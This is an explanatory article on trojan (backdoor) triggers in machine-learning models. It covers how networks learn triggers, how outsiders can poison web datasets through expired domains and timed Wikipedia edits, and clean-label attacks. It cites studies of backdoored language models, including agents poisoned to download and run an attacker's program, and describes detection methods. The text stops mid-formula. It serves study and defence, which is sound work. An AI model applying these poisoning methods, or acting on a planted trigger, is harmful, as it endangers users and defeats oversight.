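# Trojan triggers from crowdsourced data and transfer learning, and how to detect them before deployment

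## What is a trojan trigger, and how does a model learn one?

A trojan is a behaviour that someone deliberately trains or writes into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger might be a sticker in a photograph or a phrase in a text. The attacker chooses the target behaviour, such as assigning one particular label. On all other inputs, the model works as its owner expects. Many researchers call a trojan a "backdoor". The idea entered the research literature in 2017 with image classifiers, and attacks now also exist for language models, game-playing agents and malware filters. Much of the evidence on finding trojans comes from TrojAI, a program announced in 2019 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency.

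*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI)*, IARPA's program page, gives an example with traffic signs. Suppose a company trains a model to tell stop signs from speed-limit signs for a self-driving car. An attacker who can reach the training data adds a few poisoned examples, which are pictures of stop signs that each have a yellow square on the sign and the label "speed limit sign". The company trains the model, tests it and installs it. Later the attacker puts a yellow sticky note on a real stop sign, and the car drives through because the model classifies it as a speed-limit sign.

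### From a wrong label to a hidden rule

A neural network is a function f with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training searches for weights that make one total as small as possible:

total loss = Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a training picture and yᵢ its label. The loss on a picture is close to zero when the network gives its label a high probability, and it grows as that probability falls. The loss does not depend on whether the label is correct. To keep it low on both the poisoned pictures and the ordinary stop signs, the network must output "speed limit" for the first group and "stop" for the second. A network that ignored the yellow square would get one of the groups wrong, so treating the square as an exception gives a lower total loss. The same procedure that teaches the network to recognise a red octagon therefore teaches it the exception too.

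The company's test does not catch this. The company holds back some correctly labelled pictures and counts how many the model classifies correctly, but none of them shows a yellow square, so the test never triggers the exception. The high score accurately measures performance, but only on clean signs.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, carried out almost exactly this attack on a detector of US traffic signs. The trojaned detector's average accuracy on clean pictures was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained one, but it labelled 90.3% of stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. Its accuracy on clean speed-limit signs was lower than the honest detector's (82.9% against 88.3%), and its accuracy on warning signs was higher. A buyer without an honestly trained detector to compare it with would have had little reason to find these results odd. The researchers then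 stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows that a trigger learned from squares added by software can also work as a physical object, but not how reliably it does so at other distances or in other light.

### Definition and measurement

Write A for the trigger function, the operation that adds the trigger to an input, and t for the target label. A perfect trojan satisfies two conditions:

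- f(x) = y for every clean input x with correct label y
- f(A(x)) = t for every input to which the attacker applies A

Real models make mistakes, so researchers measure how closely they meet each condition. Clean accuracy is the share of clean inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the target behaviour. The ASR formula in *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026) leaves out inputs whose correct label is already t.

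In a hypothetical example, an attacker wants a model to classify any sign with a yellow square as "speed limit". The 100 test pictures show 40 stop signs, 30 speed-limit signs and 30 warning signs. The trojaned model classifies 92 of them correctly without the square, so its clean accuracy is 92%. The tester then adds the square to the 70 pictures that do not show speed-limit signs. If the model classifies 63 of these as "speed limit", the attack success rate (ASR) is 63/70, or 90%.

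A model without a trojan, which the square does not affect, might still mistake 2 of the same 70 signs for speed-limit signs. This ordinary error would give it an apparent ASR of about 3%. If it also classified 28 of the 30 real speed-limit signs correctly, someone who added the square to all 100 pictures and counted every "speed limit" answer would get an apparent ASR of 30%. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on defences, defines ASR simply as activations divided by triggered inputs, so a reader who compares rates across papers has to check which inputs were counted.

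### Why networks pick up triggers so readily

TrojAI's program manager, Kristopher Reese, said in IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) that models "can be trojaned with relative ease". One reason is that a trigger is usually a much simpler cue than the thing it overrides. A yellow square looks much the same in every poisoned picture, whereas stop signs vary with angle, weather and distance, and networks tend to learn the simplest predictive feature first. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), the loss on poisoned examples fell much faster than the loss on clean ones in the first few passes through the data, for all nine attacks tested. *BackdoorBench* (2024) reproduced this pattern in most cases but found exceptions with BadNets-style triggers, where the network learned the poisoned examples more slowly than the clean ones and still ended with a high attack success rate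 (ASR).

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a mathematical account for a deliberately small model. Their data form two clean clusters of points, one per class. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, shifts those points a distance α in the trigger's direction, and gives them the other class's label. A small π makes the poisoning hard to find in the data, and a small α makes the trigger hard to see. The model is a single neuron:

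f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

Without the squared term, this model is a linear classifier, and the trigger affects it only by shifting the average of the poisoned points. To keep the ASR constant as π shrinks, the attacker must raise α in proportion to 1/π^(1/2). With the squared term, α only has to grow in proportion to 1/π^(1/4), because once the direction u lines up with the trigger, the term acts as a trigger detector whose contribution grows with the fourth power of α. If there are a hundredth as many poisoned examples, the trigger must be ten times as strong for the linear model, but only about three times as strong for the model with the squared term.

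Clean accuracy barely changes in either case. Poisoning shifts the decision margins of the two clean classes by opposite amounts, so the gain in accuracy on one class cancels the loss on the other to first order, leaving a net change of order π². The exact exponents apply to an idealised setting with Gaussian data and u fixed at its best direction. But in experiments on small image datasets, networks that learned their own features also needed weaker triggers than networks with frozen features.

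Gu and colleagues found something like this detector in the last convolutional layer of a trojaned network for detecting signs, where three groups of neurons became active only when the trigger was in the picture.

### What can serve as a trigger

According to IARPA's *TrojAI* page, the attacker must be able to control when a useful trigger appears, and the trigger must otherwise be rare so that the model does not misbehave at random and arouse suspicion. Many things meet both conditions. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI program, describes the triggers that the program's testers built.

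The simplest trigger is a patch, such as a coloured polygon on a traffic sign. Some patches worked only on one class of sign, in one position or in one colour. To teach a model to respond to the patch on only one class of sign, the testers also put it on other signs and left their labels correct, so that the patch alone was not enough to change the output. An image filter, such as a sepia tone, changes the whole picture, so a search for small, compact triggers will miss it. In text, the trigger can be a phrase. A nonsense phrase such as "mercury laboratory thermometer" rarely appears by accident, but readers notice it. They don't notice a common idiom, but innocent users will sometimes type it.

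A topic can also be a trigger, without any fixed wording. Reese and colleagues cite experiments by Grimes and co-workers in which the trigger was the subject of computer science and the target behaviour was dropping the language model's safety restrictions. For image classifiers, the trigger can be a physical object, which requires no digital editing. IARPA gives the example of a classifier that separates soldiers from civilians by their fatigues. An attacker has trained it to classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian, so putting on the patch applies the trigger function A.

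Target behaviours vary just as much. In the TrojAI datasets, an object detector failed to detect the one zebra in a herd that had the patch on it, and a language model answered a question correctly and then advertised a fictional product.

### Models built from other models

Few organisations train a large model from scratch. Most start from a pre-trained model, which someone else has trained on broad data and published, and fine-tune it by continuing its training on a smaller dataset of their own. Transfer learning is the wider practice of building a model for a new task from an existing one, either by adjusting all the weights or by replacing and retraining only the last few layers.

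The second method works because different layers of a network do different jobs. In an image model, the early layers form the encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features, that record such things as edges and shapes. The last layers turn those features into a label. The same encoder can be used for many tasks, so a developer who wants to classify Swedish signs can keep the encoder of a model for American signs and train only new final layers. This saves a lot of training, but the developer has to trust whoever trained the encoder, because the new model will include any neurons in it that respond to a trigger.

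### Three ways in

Attackers can put a trojan into a model through its training data, weights or architecture, and each route requires control of something different.

To poison data, an attacker only needs to influence some of the training examples, without access to the training run or the finished model. In the stop-sign case, the attacker also influences the labels, whereas in clean-label poisoning every poisoned example keeps a label that looks correct. Abad and colleagues mention an attacker with no digital access who puts stickers on real signs, hoping someone will photograph them for a dataset. If those photos are labeled correctly, this attacker would do better to mark speed-limit signs than stop signs, so that the square appears with the label "speed limit". The network would learn this association less strongly, since the sign itself already gives it enough to predict the label.

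An attacker who has the model file can edit the weights directly. Reese and colleagues describe BadEdit, a method for language models that treats one block of the network as a store of keys and values. The attacker feeds in text with the trigger, records the key that the block computes for it, and searches for a value that would make the model produce the target output. A closed-form equation then gives the change in weights that makes the block return that value for that key. BadEdit used 15 clean samples and their poisoned counterparts, and often reached success rates near 100% on models of 1.5 and 6 billion parameters, which are small by present standards. The attacker still has to get people to use the altered file, for instance by uploading it to a public repository under a name close to the original's.

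The third route changes the architecture, the layers and operations that use the weights. An attacker might add a second network that looks for the trigger and overrides the first, or hide the same function in a modified activation or pooling layer. This works only if the user accepts the attacker's network definition. TrojAI set such attacks aside as comparatively easy to find, because most models follow well-known published designs. A buyer can compare the definition with the original, and the seller would have to justify any difference. This reasoning holds for standard designs but is weaker for custom-built models, which have no published original.

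So far, the evidence for all three routes comes from laboratories. Reese and colleagues report no hidden triggers in real-world use. They also ran TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. These results are only modestly reassuring because a detector can miss a trojan.

### Adversarial examples and ordinary errors

Trojans are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model fail. An attacker making an adversarial example starts with a finished, unpoisoned model and searches for a change to the input that the model mishandles. A trojan attacker chooses the trigger first, then trains or edits the model to respond to it. Either attack can use a sticker on a stop sign, but the adversarial sticker needs a pattern found by that search, while a trojan attacker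 can use a plain yellow note.

An inspector who has only the finished model cannot observe that order of events. If a patch reliably flips the output, the cause may be poisoned training or a weakness the model would have had anyway, and some attackers have used adversarial patterns as their triggers. A badly trained model may also regularly mistake one class for another without a trigger, and detectors in the TrojAI program raised many false alarms over such models. The testers then made their models as accurate, and as resistant to adversarial examples, as they reasonably could. Detectors still confused ordinary misclassification with trojans, so the teams that built them had to add filters to screen it out.

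## How can an outsider plant a trigger in a public dataset?

To poison training data, an attacker must first get poisoned examples into the dataset. Most early papers on poisoning assumed the attacker could do this. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined this step for crowdsourced datasets, which gather material from web pages and public contributors that the datasets' users do not control. They found two methods available to an outsider with little money and no inside knowledge, both of which work because web pages change.

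### Buying the addresses in a list of links

Most large public image datasets are lists that give each picture's web address and a caption or label. The maintainers do not distribute the pictures themselves because storing billions of them is expensive and republishing them can breach privacy or copyright. Anyone training on the dataset runs a program that downloads the pictures from their addresses, often years after the maintainers compiled the list.

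By the time someone downloads the dataset, some of the web addresses in its list have new owners. A website's owner only rents its domain name, and when the owner stops paying, anyone else can register it. The new owner decides which picture the server sends, while the caption in the list stays the same. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the person downloading the dataset gets a different picture from the one the maintainers saw.

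The team examined ten datasets, three of faces and seven of captioned images. They looked up every domain from two data centres in May and again in August 2022, and counted it as expired only if all four lookups failed. They then calculated what share of the images a buyer could control by spending $1,000 on expired domains, starting with those that offered the most images per dollar.

| Dataset | Released | Entries (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) | Hashes of the images |
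|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | before the study |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | before the study |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | none |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | added |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | added |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | added |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | perceptual only |
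| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | added |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% | added |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% | added |

Older lists contain more expired domains, but even a tiny share of a large list is a lot of images. In LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 40,000 images, and controlling them cost less than $60 a year at July 2023 prices. The team found that $1,000 could buy control of 0.1% of COYO-700M even on the day of its release, because some domains had expired during the nearly one year its makers spent collecting the addresses.

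The attack only affects people who download the images after the attacker buys the domains, so the researchers measured how many people still download them. They bought six domains from each dataset, set up servers that returned an error instead of an image, and logged the requests. To exclude ordinary web crawlers, they counted a computer only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains and those images made up at least half of its requests to those domains. They recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

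Someone who buys a domain cannot rewrite the dataset's captions, but can choose domains whose captions suit the attack. The team tested this on a private copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, on domains that would have cost $1,000 in total. In 60% of cases, a model trained on this copy gave a chosen photograph the wrong label the team wanted. In a similar test, they got a safety filter to classify a chosen image as unsafe more than 90% of the time. Each experiment targeted one particular image and used no trigger, so the results show that the route works at this scale, but not how many images a trigger would need.

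### Editing a page just before the snapshot

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers remove most vandalism within minutes, so an edit made at a random time would rarely reach a training set. Wikipedia forbids crawlers on the live site and offers snapshots of the whole encyclopedia instead, so developers use those. The snapshot program runs twice a month for the English edition and works through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. Carlini and colleagues could use earlier snapshots to predict when it would reach a given article, in most cases to within about half an hour. If an attacker edits the article shortly before then, the edit stays in the snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer reverts it on the live site ten minutes later.

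The researchers used 18 months of edit history, without editing anything themselves, to see how long unwanted edits last. About 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. From this and the errors in their predictions, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. Of the 35 other languages they studied, 22 were easier to poison than English, and the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

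These percentages are probably too high for a real attack. Wikipedia limits how fast an account can edit and blocks abusive ones, and nobody could vandalise hundreds of thousands of articles without being noticed. The researchers also chose the best timing with hindsight. But an attacker who needs only a few hundred documents would stay far below these limits.

After the team notified the maintainers, six of the ten datasets began including cryptographic hashes, which let a downloader reject any picture that has changed. The researchers also added this check as an option to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their servers. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the researchers do not report any change to its snapshots. Three more datasets, published after the first version of the paper, had no hashes.

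### How many poisoned examples does a trigger need?

Carlini and Terzis measured this in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) for models like CLIP, which learn from captioned pictures. These models have an image encoder f and a text encoder g. Training raises the inner product ⟨f(a), g(b)⟩ when picture a and caption b belong together and lowers it when they do not. To classify a new picture, the user compares its features with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest match.

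To make the poisoned examples, the researchers put a small chequered patch on ordinary pictures and paired them with captions that mentioned the target label, such as "basketball". Training could have fitted these pairs by changing the text encoder instead of the image encoder, which would not have helped the attacker. The researchers made this less likely by using many different captions, because it is easier for training to change how the image encoder responds to one patch than to change the features of all those captions. With 300 poisoned examples among 3 million, the patch produced the target label about half the time, although it covered less than 1% of the picture. A separate attack, which used no trigger and aimed to make the model mislabel one chosen picture, had a 40% chance of success with three poisoned examples.

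The researchers also varied the size of the dataset. With 300 poisoned examples, the trojan was about equally strong whether the dataset held 50,000 examples or 3 million. With 75, it was just as strong up to a million examples and then weakened. To save computing time, they measured the trojan's strength indirectly, by how similar the encoder's features became for any two pictures with the patch. This similarity predicts how often the model gives both pictures the same label.

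Four years later, researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found a similar pattern in language models (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget well, and also tried half and double that amount for the two smallest sizes. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran each setting three times.

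Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when a text is improbable, and a rise of 50 meant visibly damaged text. With 250 or 500 documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but 100 documents did not work. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one.

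The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the data for a trojan that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, and for attacks during fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to reach an attack success rate (ASR) above 80%, whether the fine-tuning set held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

One plausible reason is that clean documents rarely contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to teach the model to behave normally after it. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset the remaining dilution.

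### Why a fixed number changes the risk

Before this study, researchers usually expressed the attacker's task as a percentage, often 0.1% of the training data. For a poisoned document of 1,680 tokens, the average in Souly and colleagues' experiment, the two assumptions give very different results:

| Training data | Documents needed at 0.1% | Documents needed at a fixed number |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | about 7,100 | 250 |
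| 260 billion tokens | about 155,000 | 250 |

Not every page an attacker publishes ends up in a training set. If one in a hundred does, the attacker has to publish 25,000 pages in the fixed-number case and more than 15 million at 0.1%. One person with a script could publish 25,000. A larger dataset also covers more of the web, which gives the attacker more places to publish.

Inspection by hand becomes less useful too. Suppose 260 billion tokens make up 260 million documents, and an inspector reads 10,000 of them at random. The inspector would expect to see about six poisoned documents if the data contained 155,000, but would have only about a 1% chance of seeing even one if it contained 250.

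All this depends on the number staying fixed well beyond the conditions of the experiment. The largest training set had 260 billion tokens, while developers now train large models on trillions. Gibberish is also an easy behaviour to teach, and Anthropic limits its summary of the result to simple backdoors with "low-stakes behaviors". The team also didn't put the models through the full later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, and a small simulation of that training removed most of the trojan's effect.

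Experiments in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) suggest that there is a minimum number of poisoned examples, but it is not always 250. The researchers fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B to answer someone called Michael in German. With 100,000 clean examples, 500 poisoned ones were enough and 400 were not. The minimum seemed to depend on the batch size, which is the number of examples processed before each update to the model's weights. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean data weakened the behaviour once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. With 1,500, the highest rate of German answers in each run stayed between 42% and 62%, even with 400,000 clean examples. Adding clean data matters near the minimum but hardly at all above it, and Carlini and Terzis had seen much the same with 75 and 300 poisoned pictures.

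The rule does not hold for every kind of poisoning. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested a fine-tuning attack that made models mention a chosen entity. The attack worked as well with 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 as with 4,000 among 10,000, so its success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples.

It is less clear how much poison an attacker needs to plant a more harmful behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The target behaviour was to download and run a program from the attacker's server. One trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur on a victim's machine without any action by the attacker. Many of the poisoned documents were plain technical prose that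 stated the rule linking trigger to behaviour, for example in a note about a routine software fix. In most settings these documents worked better than imitation conversations, and they have fewer features for a filter to detect.

With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with the file path. The 0.6-billion-parameter agent, trained on the same amount of data, did so on only 13.1%, so here too the larger model was easier to poison. But 0.1% of this dataset is 100 million tokens, over 200 times the amount in Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents. The attack on the largest model still sometimes succeeded at 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in those documents. The two results are not directly comparable, because Hu and colleagues measured success after the agents' later training,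 whereas Souly and colleagues measured it before any such training.

### Poison with correct labels

Carlini and Terzis's attack relies on nobody checking the data, because a reviewer would find captions about basketball under pictures with no basketball in them. Clean-label poisoning avoids this problem. It came out of earlier work on smaller datasets that people do check.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, wanted a network to mislabel one chosen picture t, say a photograph of a particular dog that should come out as "fish". They started from an ordinary picture b of a fish and searched for an altered picture x that made this sum as small as possible:

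‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f is the encoder. The first term makes the encoder's features for x match those of the dog, and the second keeps x looking like the fish. The number β sets the balance between them. A person who sees x correctly labels it "fish". If a developer then keeps the encoder and trains only a new final layer, that layer learns to map x's point in feature space to "fish", and the dog lies at almost the same point.

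In this kind of transfer learning, a single poisoned picture could be enough. When the researchers trained the whole network, the encoder could learn to tell the two pictures apart, so they needed about 50 poisoned pictures, each with a faint overlay of the dog.

This attack has no trigger, so the attacker must know in advance which picture the model will see. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash removed this limitation in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019). They altered correctly labelled pictures so that their features matched those of other pictures with a patch on them. The patch did not appear in the training data, so a reviewer searching for it would have found nothing. The attacker first showed it to the model after training.

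These early attacks depended heavily on the encoder. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) noted that earlier clean-label attackers had needed complete knowledge of the victim's model, and presented poisoned pictures that also worked on unknown models. *MetaPoison* (2020), which also used no trigger, reported the first clean-label success against networks trained from scratch. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) noted that the 2019 hidden-trigger attack failed on such networks, and presented a version that worked. The new attack alters the pictures so that training on them would push the weights in nearly the same direction as training on openly mislabelled pictures with the trigger.

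Disguising poisoned examples with correct labels means an attacker needs more of them. According to Carlini and Terzis, earlier clean-label attacks needed to poison about 1% of the training data on average, a hundred times the share in their own experiment. An attacker has no reason to use these methods on an unchecked collection of web pages. They matter more for small datasets that experts label by hand. They also matter more for developers who reuse a well-known public encoder, because an attacker can download the same encoder and prepare the pictures on it.

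### Has anyone done it?

Published searches have not found a real poisoning attack on a web-scale dataset. Carlini and colleagues, who knew of no such attack, looked for domains that had a new owner and different pictures since the dataset's release, as would be expected if someone had bought a domain to poison the dataset. They checked every domain with more than ten images in Conceptual Captions 3M, for which they still had the original pictures. One domain fitted the pattern, but it belonged to a speculator whose server answered every request with an advertisement.

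No domain in LAION-400M fit the pattern of an attack. The search was harder there because, by August 2022, about 183 million images no longer closely matched the originals, mostly for innocent reasons as far as the team could tell. The team examined a random sample of a few thousand domains and found nothing malicious. The search covered only two datasets and one method of attack, so it would have missed a poisoned Wikipedia edit or a new page that an attacker wrote for crawlers to collect. TrojAI also found no coordinated attack when it scanned finished models in public repositories, a method that does not depend on how the poison got in.

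Some real incidents resemble trojans but work differently. Attackers have uploaded model files that run malicious code on the computer of anyone who loads them. This attack does not require the model to learn anything, so the right tool for detecting it is a malware scanner. Spammers have tried to shift Gmail's spam filter gradually by influencing what it learns. This is data poisoning, but the spammers are trying to get ordinary spam through, without a secret trigger.

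Propaganda is harder to separate from a trojan. Someone can fill the web with false articles in the hope that language models will repeat them. Since a topic can serve as a trigger, a model that gives false answers on one topic may look trojaned. The practical difference is that anyone can see the false answers by asking about the topic directly, without knowing a secret trigger.

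## Can a public dataset be cleaned of poisoned examples?

IARPA writes that AI development increasingly depends on "vast, public, crowdsourced data sets that are impractical to secure or monitor", so its TrojAI program inspects finished models. Simple arithmetic supports IARPA's claim when people have to review the data by hand. Software is much better at removing poisoned examples in some experiments, but using it requires the training data and enough computing power to train a model on it.

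### Looking at every picture

The three largest LAION lists in the table above together make up LAION-5B, which has more than 5.85 billion entries according to LAION (2023), the non-profit that compiled it. A reviewer who spends one second on each picture and works 2,000 hours a year gets through 7.2 million pictures, so viewing the whole dataset once would take about 810 person-years. At five seconds per picture, which leaves time to read the caption, it would take about 4,100 person-years.

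A random audit is cheaper. If 250 of N pictures are poisoned, the chance that an audit of n pictures includes at least one of them is about 1 − (1 − 250/N)ⁿ. For LAION-5B, this gives:

| Pictures checked | Time at one second each | Chance of meeting a poisoned one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 hours | 0.04% |
| 1 million | 7 weeks | 4% |
| 16 million | 2.2 years | 50% |
| 70 million | 9.7 years | 95% |

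A large company could pay for ten person-years of review, but its reviewers would most likely see only a few of the 250 poisoned pictures. If a reviewer recognised the trigger in one of them, software could search for the rest. Otherwise, reviewers would have to find them one by one. Cutting the number from 250 to 100, which was too few to work in Souly and colleagues' language models, would require looking at about 60% of the dataset, which would take nearly 490 person-years.

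Poisoned pictures are hard to recognise even in a small dataset, because the reviewer does not know what the trigger is and real street signs often have stickers on them. Clean-label poisoned pictures appear to be correctly labelled, and in Saha and colleagues' version they do not even show the trigger. If the dataset links to pictures instead of storing them, the pictures can also change after the review.

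### A known kind of content that the filters missed

LAION-5B has already gone through one large cleaning, for child sexual abuse material. LAION had filtered the dataset for illegal content before releasing it. In late 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched the released version with several tools, including classifiers and PhotoDNA, a program that recognises known images even after small changes. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reports many hundreds of known illegal images, plus new ones that outside organisations later verified. 404 Media reports 3,226 suspected cases, of which outsiders had validated 1,008. The search ran from about September to December, Thiel told Tech Policy Press in *exposing the rotten reality of ai training data*. LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December.

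LAION (2024) describes Re-LAION-5B, the cleaned version it released eight months later. Child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada supplied 16.2 million hashes (short codes computed from a file or a web address) of known illegal images and links, and Thiel supplied about 3,000 more. LAION compared them with hashes of its own pictures and removed 2,236 matching links, many of them probably dead. It had computed its own hashes in early 2023, after Carlini and colleagues' work on poisoning, so nobody had to open a suspect link.

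LAION also removed entries that its classifier rated as probably unsafe, and published two versions of the dataset. The less strict version leaves out the roughly 65 million entries that scored above 0.95 and matched a list of suspicious keywords. The stricter version leaves out all entries that scored above 0.45, roughly 176 million. LAION concluded that current filters alone are not reliable enough and recommended that other dataset builders also use hash lists from expert organisations.

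Poisoned examples would be harder to find, because Thiel and LAION had lists of known examples to search for, and nobody has such a list for a trigger that an attacker has just invented. The 2,236 links were 0.000038% of the dataset, and 250 poisoned pictures would be about a ninth as many. The Stanford group also warned, according to IT World Canada, that it is hard to clean an open dataset or stop its distribution when no central authority hosts the data.

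### Splitting each label into two groups

The best-known software methods work even when the trigger is unknown. They first train a network on the suspect data, letting it learn any trojan, and then use what it has learned to find the poisoned examples.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that a trojaned network gives the same label to a speed-limit sign and to a stop sign with a sticker, but for different reasons. In one case it has recognised a speed-limit sign, and in the other a stop sign plus the trigger. This difference should be visible in the activations of the last hidden layer, the numbers from which the network computes its answer. The method has five steps:

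1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Sort the examples by label and compress each one's activations to about ten numbers.
4. Split each label's examples into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that repeatedly assigns each point to the nearer of two centres and then recomputes the centres.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

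The last step is necessary because k-means returns two clusters even for clean data. One test is to compare the sizes of the clusters. Clean labels split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while labels with 15% poison usually split 85 to 15. A slower but more reliable test is to train a new network without the suspect cluster, then use it to classify that cluster's examples. If the network assigns more of them to some other single class than to their given label, the cluster is probably poisoned.

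When the researchers poisoned 10% of the examples under each label in a set of handwritten digits, the method put 99.97% of examples in the right group, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. The method made no mistakes on traffic signs with 15% or 33% poison, or on film reviews with 10%.

These are very large shares of poison compared with a few hundred examples on the web. In the traffic-sign data, the researchers could not plant a working trojan with 10% or less, so they could not test detection at those levels. The method assumes that the poison is a minority of its label but large enough for k-means to separate from the rest. If only one example in ten thousand is poisoned, the two clusters will probably reflect an ordinary difference, such as day and night. The method also assumes that the network's features for the poisoned examples resemble those of a different class,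 which clean-label poisoning can prevent. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) adds that clustering by features can fail when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel.

### Removing the outliers in one direction

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also start with a network trained on the suspect data, but give each example a score instead of a cluster. For each label, the method works as follows:

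1. Compute the features R(xᵢ) of every example with that label, using one of the network's later layers.
2. Centre them by subtracting their average R̄.
3. Stack the centred features into a matrix and find its top singular vector v, the direction in which the examples vary most.
4. Give each example the score ((R(xᵢ) − R̄)·v)², which is large if the example lies far from the average in that direction.
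5. Remove the 1.5m examples with the highest scores, where m is the largest number of poisoned examples the user thinks possible.

Finally, the user trains a new network from scratch on what remains.

The method works if the direction v points from the clean examples towards the poisoned ones. Let ε be the poisoned share of a label and Δ the difference between the average features of the two groups. The poison adds ε(1−ε)ΔΔᵀ to the covariance matrix, which describes how much the features vary in each direction. If Δ is long enough, this term is larger than the ordinary variation and v lines up with Δ. The researchers prove that the scores separate nearly all of the poison from the clean examples if

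‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where σ is an upper limit on the standard deviation of either group in any direction. With 10% poison, the two averages must be about 8σ apart, but with 0.01% they must be about 245σ apart. The condition is sufficient, not necessary, and the researchers did not try to find the best constant. Still, it shows why this method gets harder to rely on as the poison gets rarer.

The team tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with ten labels and 5,000 pictures per label. In eight main examples with 500 poisoned pictures each, the attack success rate (ASR) was between about 90% and 99.9% before cleaning. The method left at most seven poisoned pictures in each, and after retraining the ASR was close to the ordinary error rate of a network trained on clean data. In the worst example, with 250 poisoned pictures, 57 remained, but the ASR still fell from 74% to 2%. Since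 the user does not know which label the attacker chose, the method removes pictures from all ten. With m = 500, it discards 7,500 pictures to remove at most 500 poisoned ones, but clean accuracy hardly changed.

The method did badly on Saha and colleagues' hidden triggers. They ran it on 800 pictures, 100 of them poisoned, and even specified which label to check. It flagged 135 pictures, but for most pairs of classes none of them was poisoned. Picking 135 at random would have found about 17 poisoned pictures. Saha and colleagues explain that the poisoned and clean pictures were close together in the network's features, and the method needs distance between them to tell them apart.

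### Finding poison among captioned pictures

Both methods need to sort the data by label first, but captioned pictures from the web have no fixed labels. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for labels by comparing each picture with a random sample of the others.

The researchers trained CLIP models on poisoned copies of Conceptual Captions 3M. Many of the dataset's links had died, so they could download only 2.3 million pairs. They then took pairs in random batches of 2,048 and measured how isolated each picture was in the model's features. The trigger makes poisoned pictures cluster tightly, far from everything else. If 0.01% of the data is poisoned, most batches contain no poisoned picture and very few contain two, so a poisoned picture's nearest neighbours are almost always distant clean ones.

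One of their scores for a picture q is

score(q) = (1/k) Σ d(q)/d(o)

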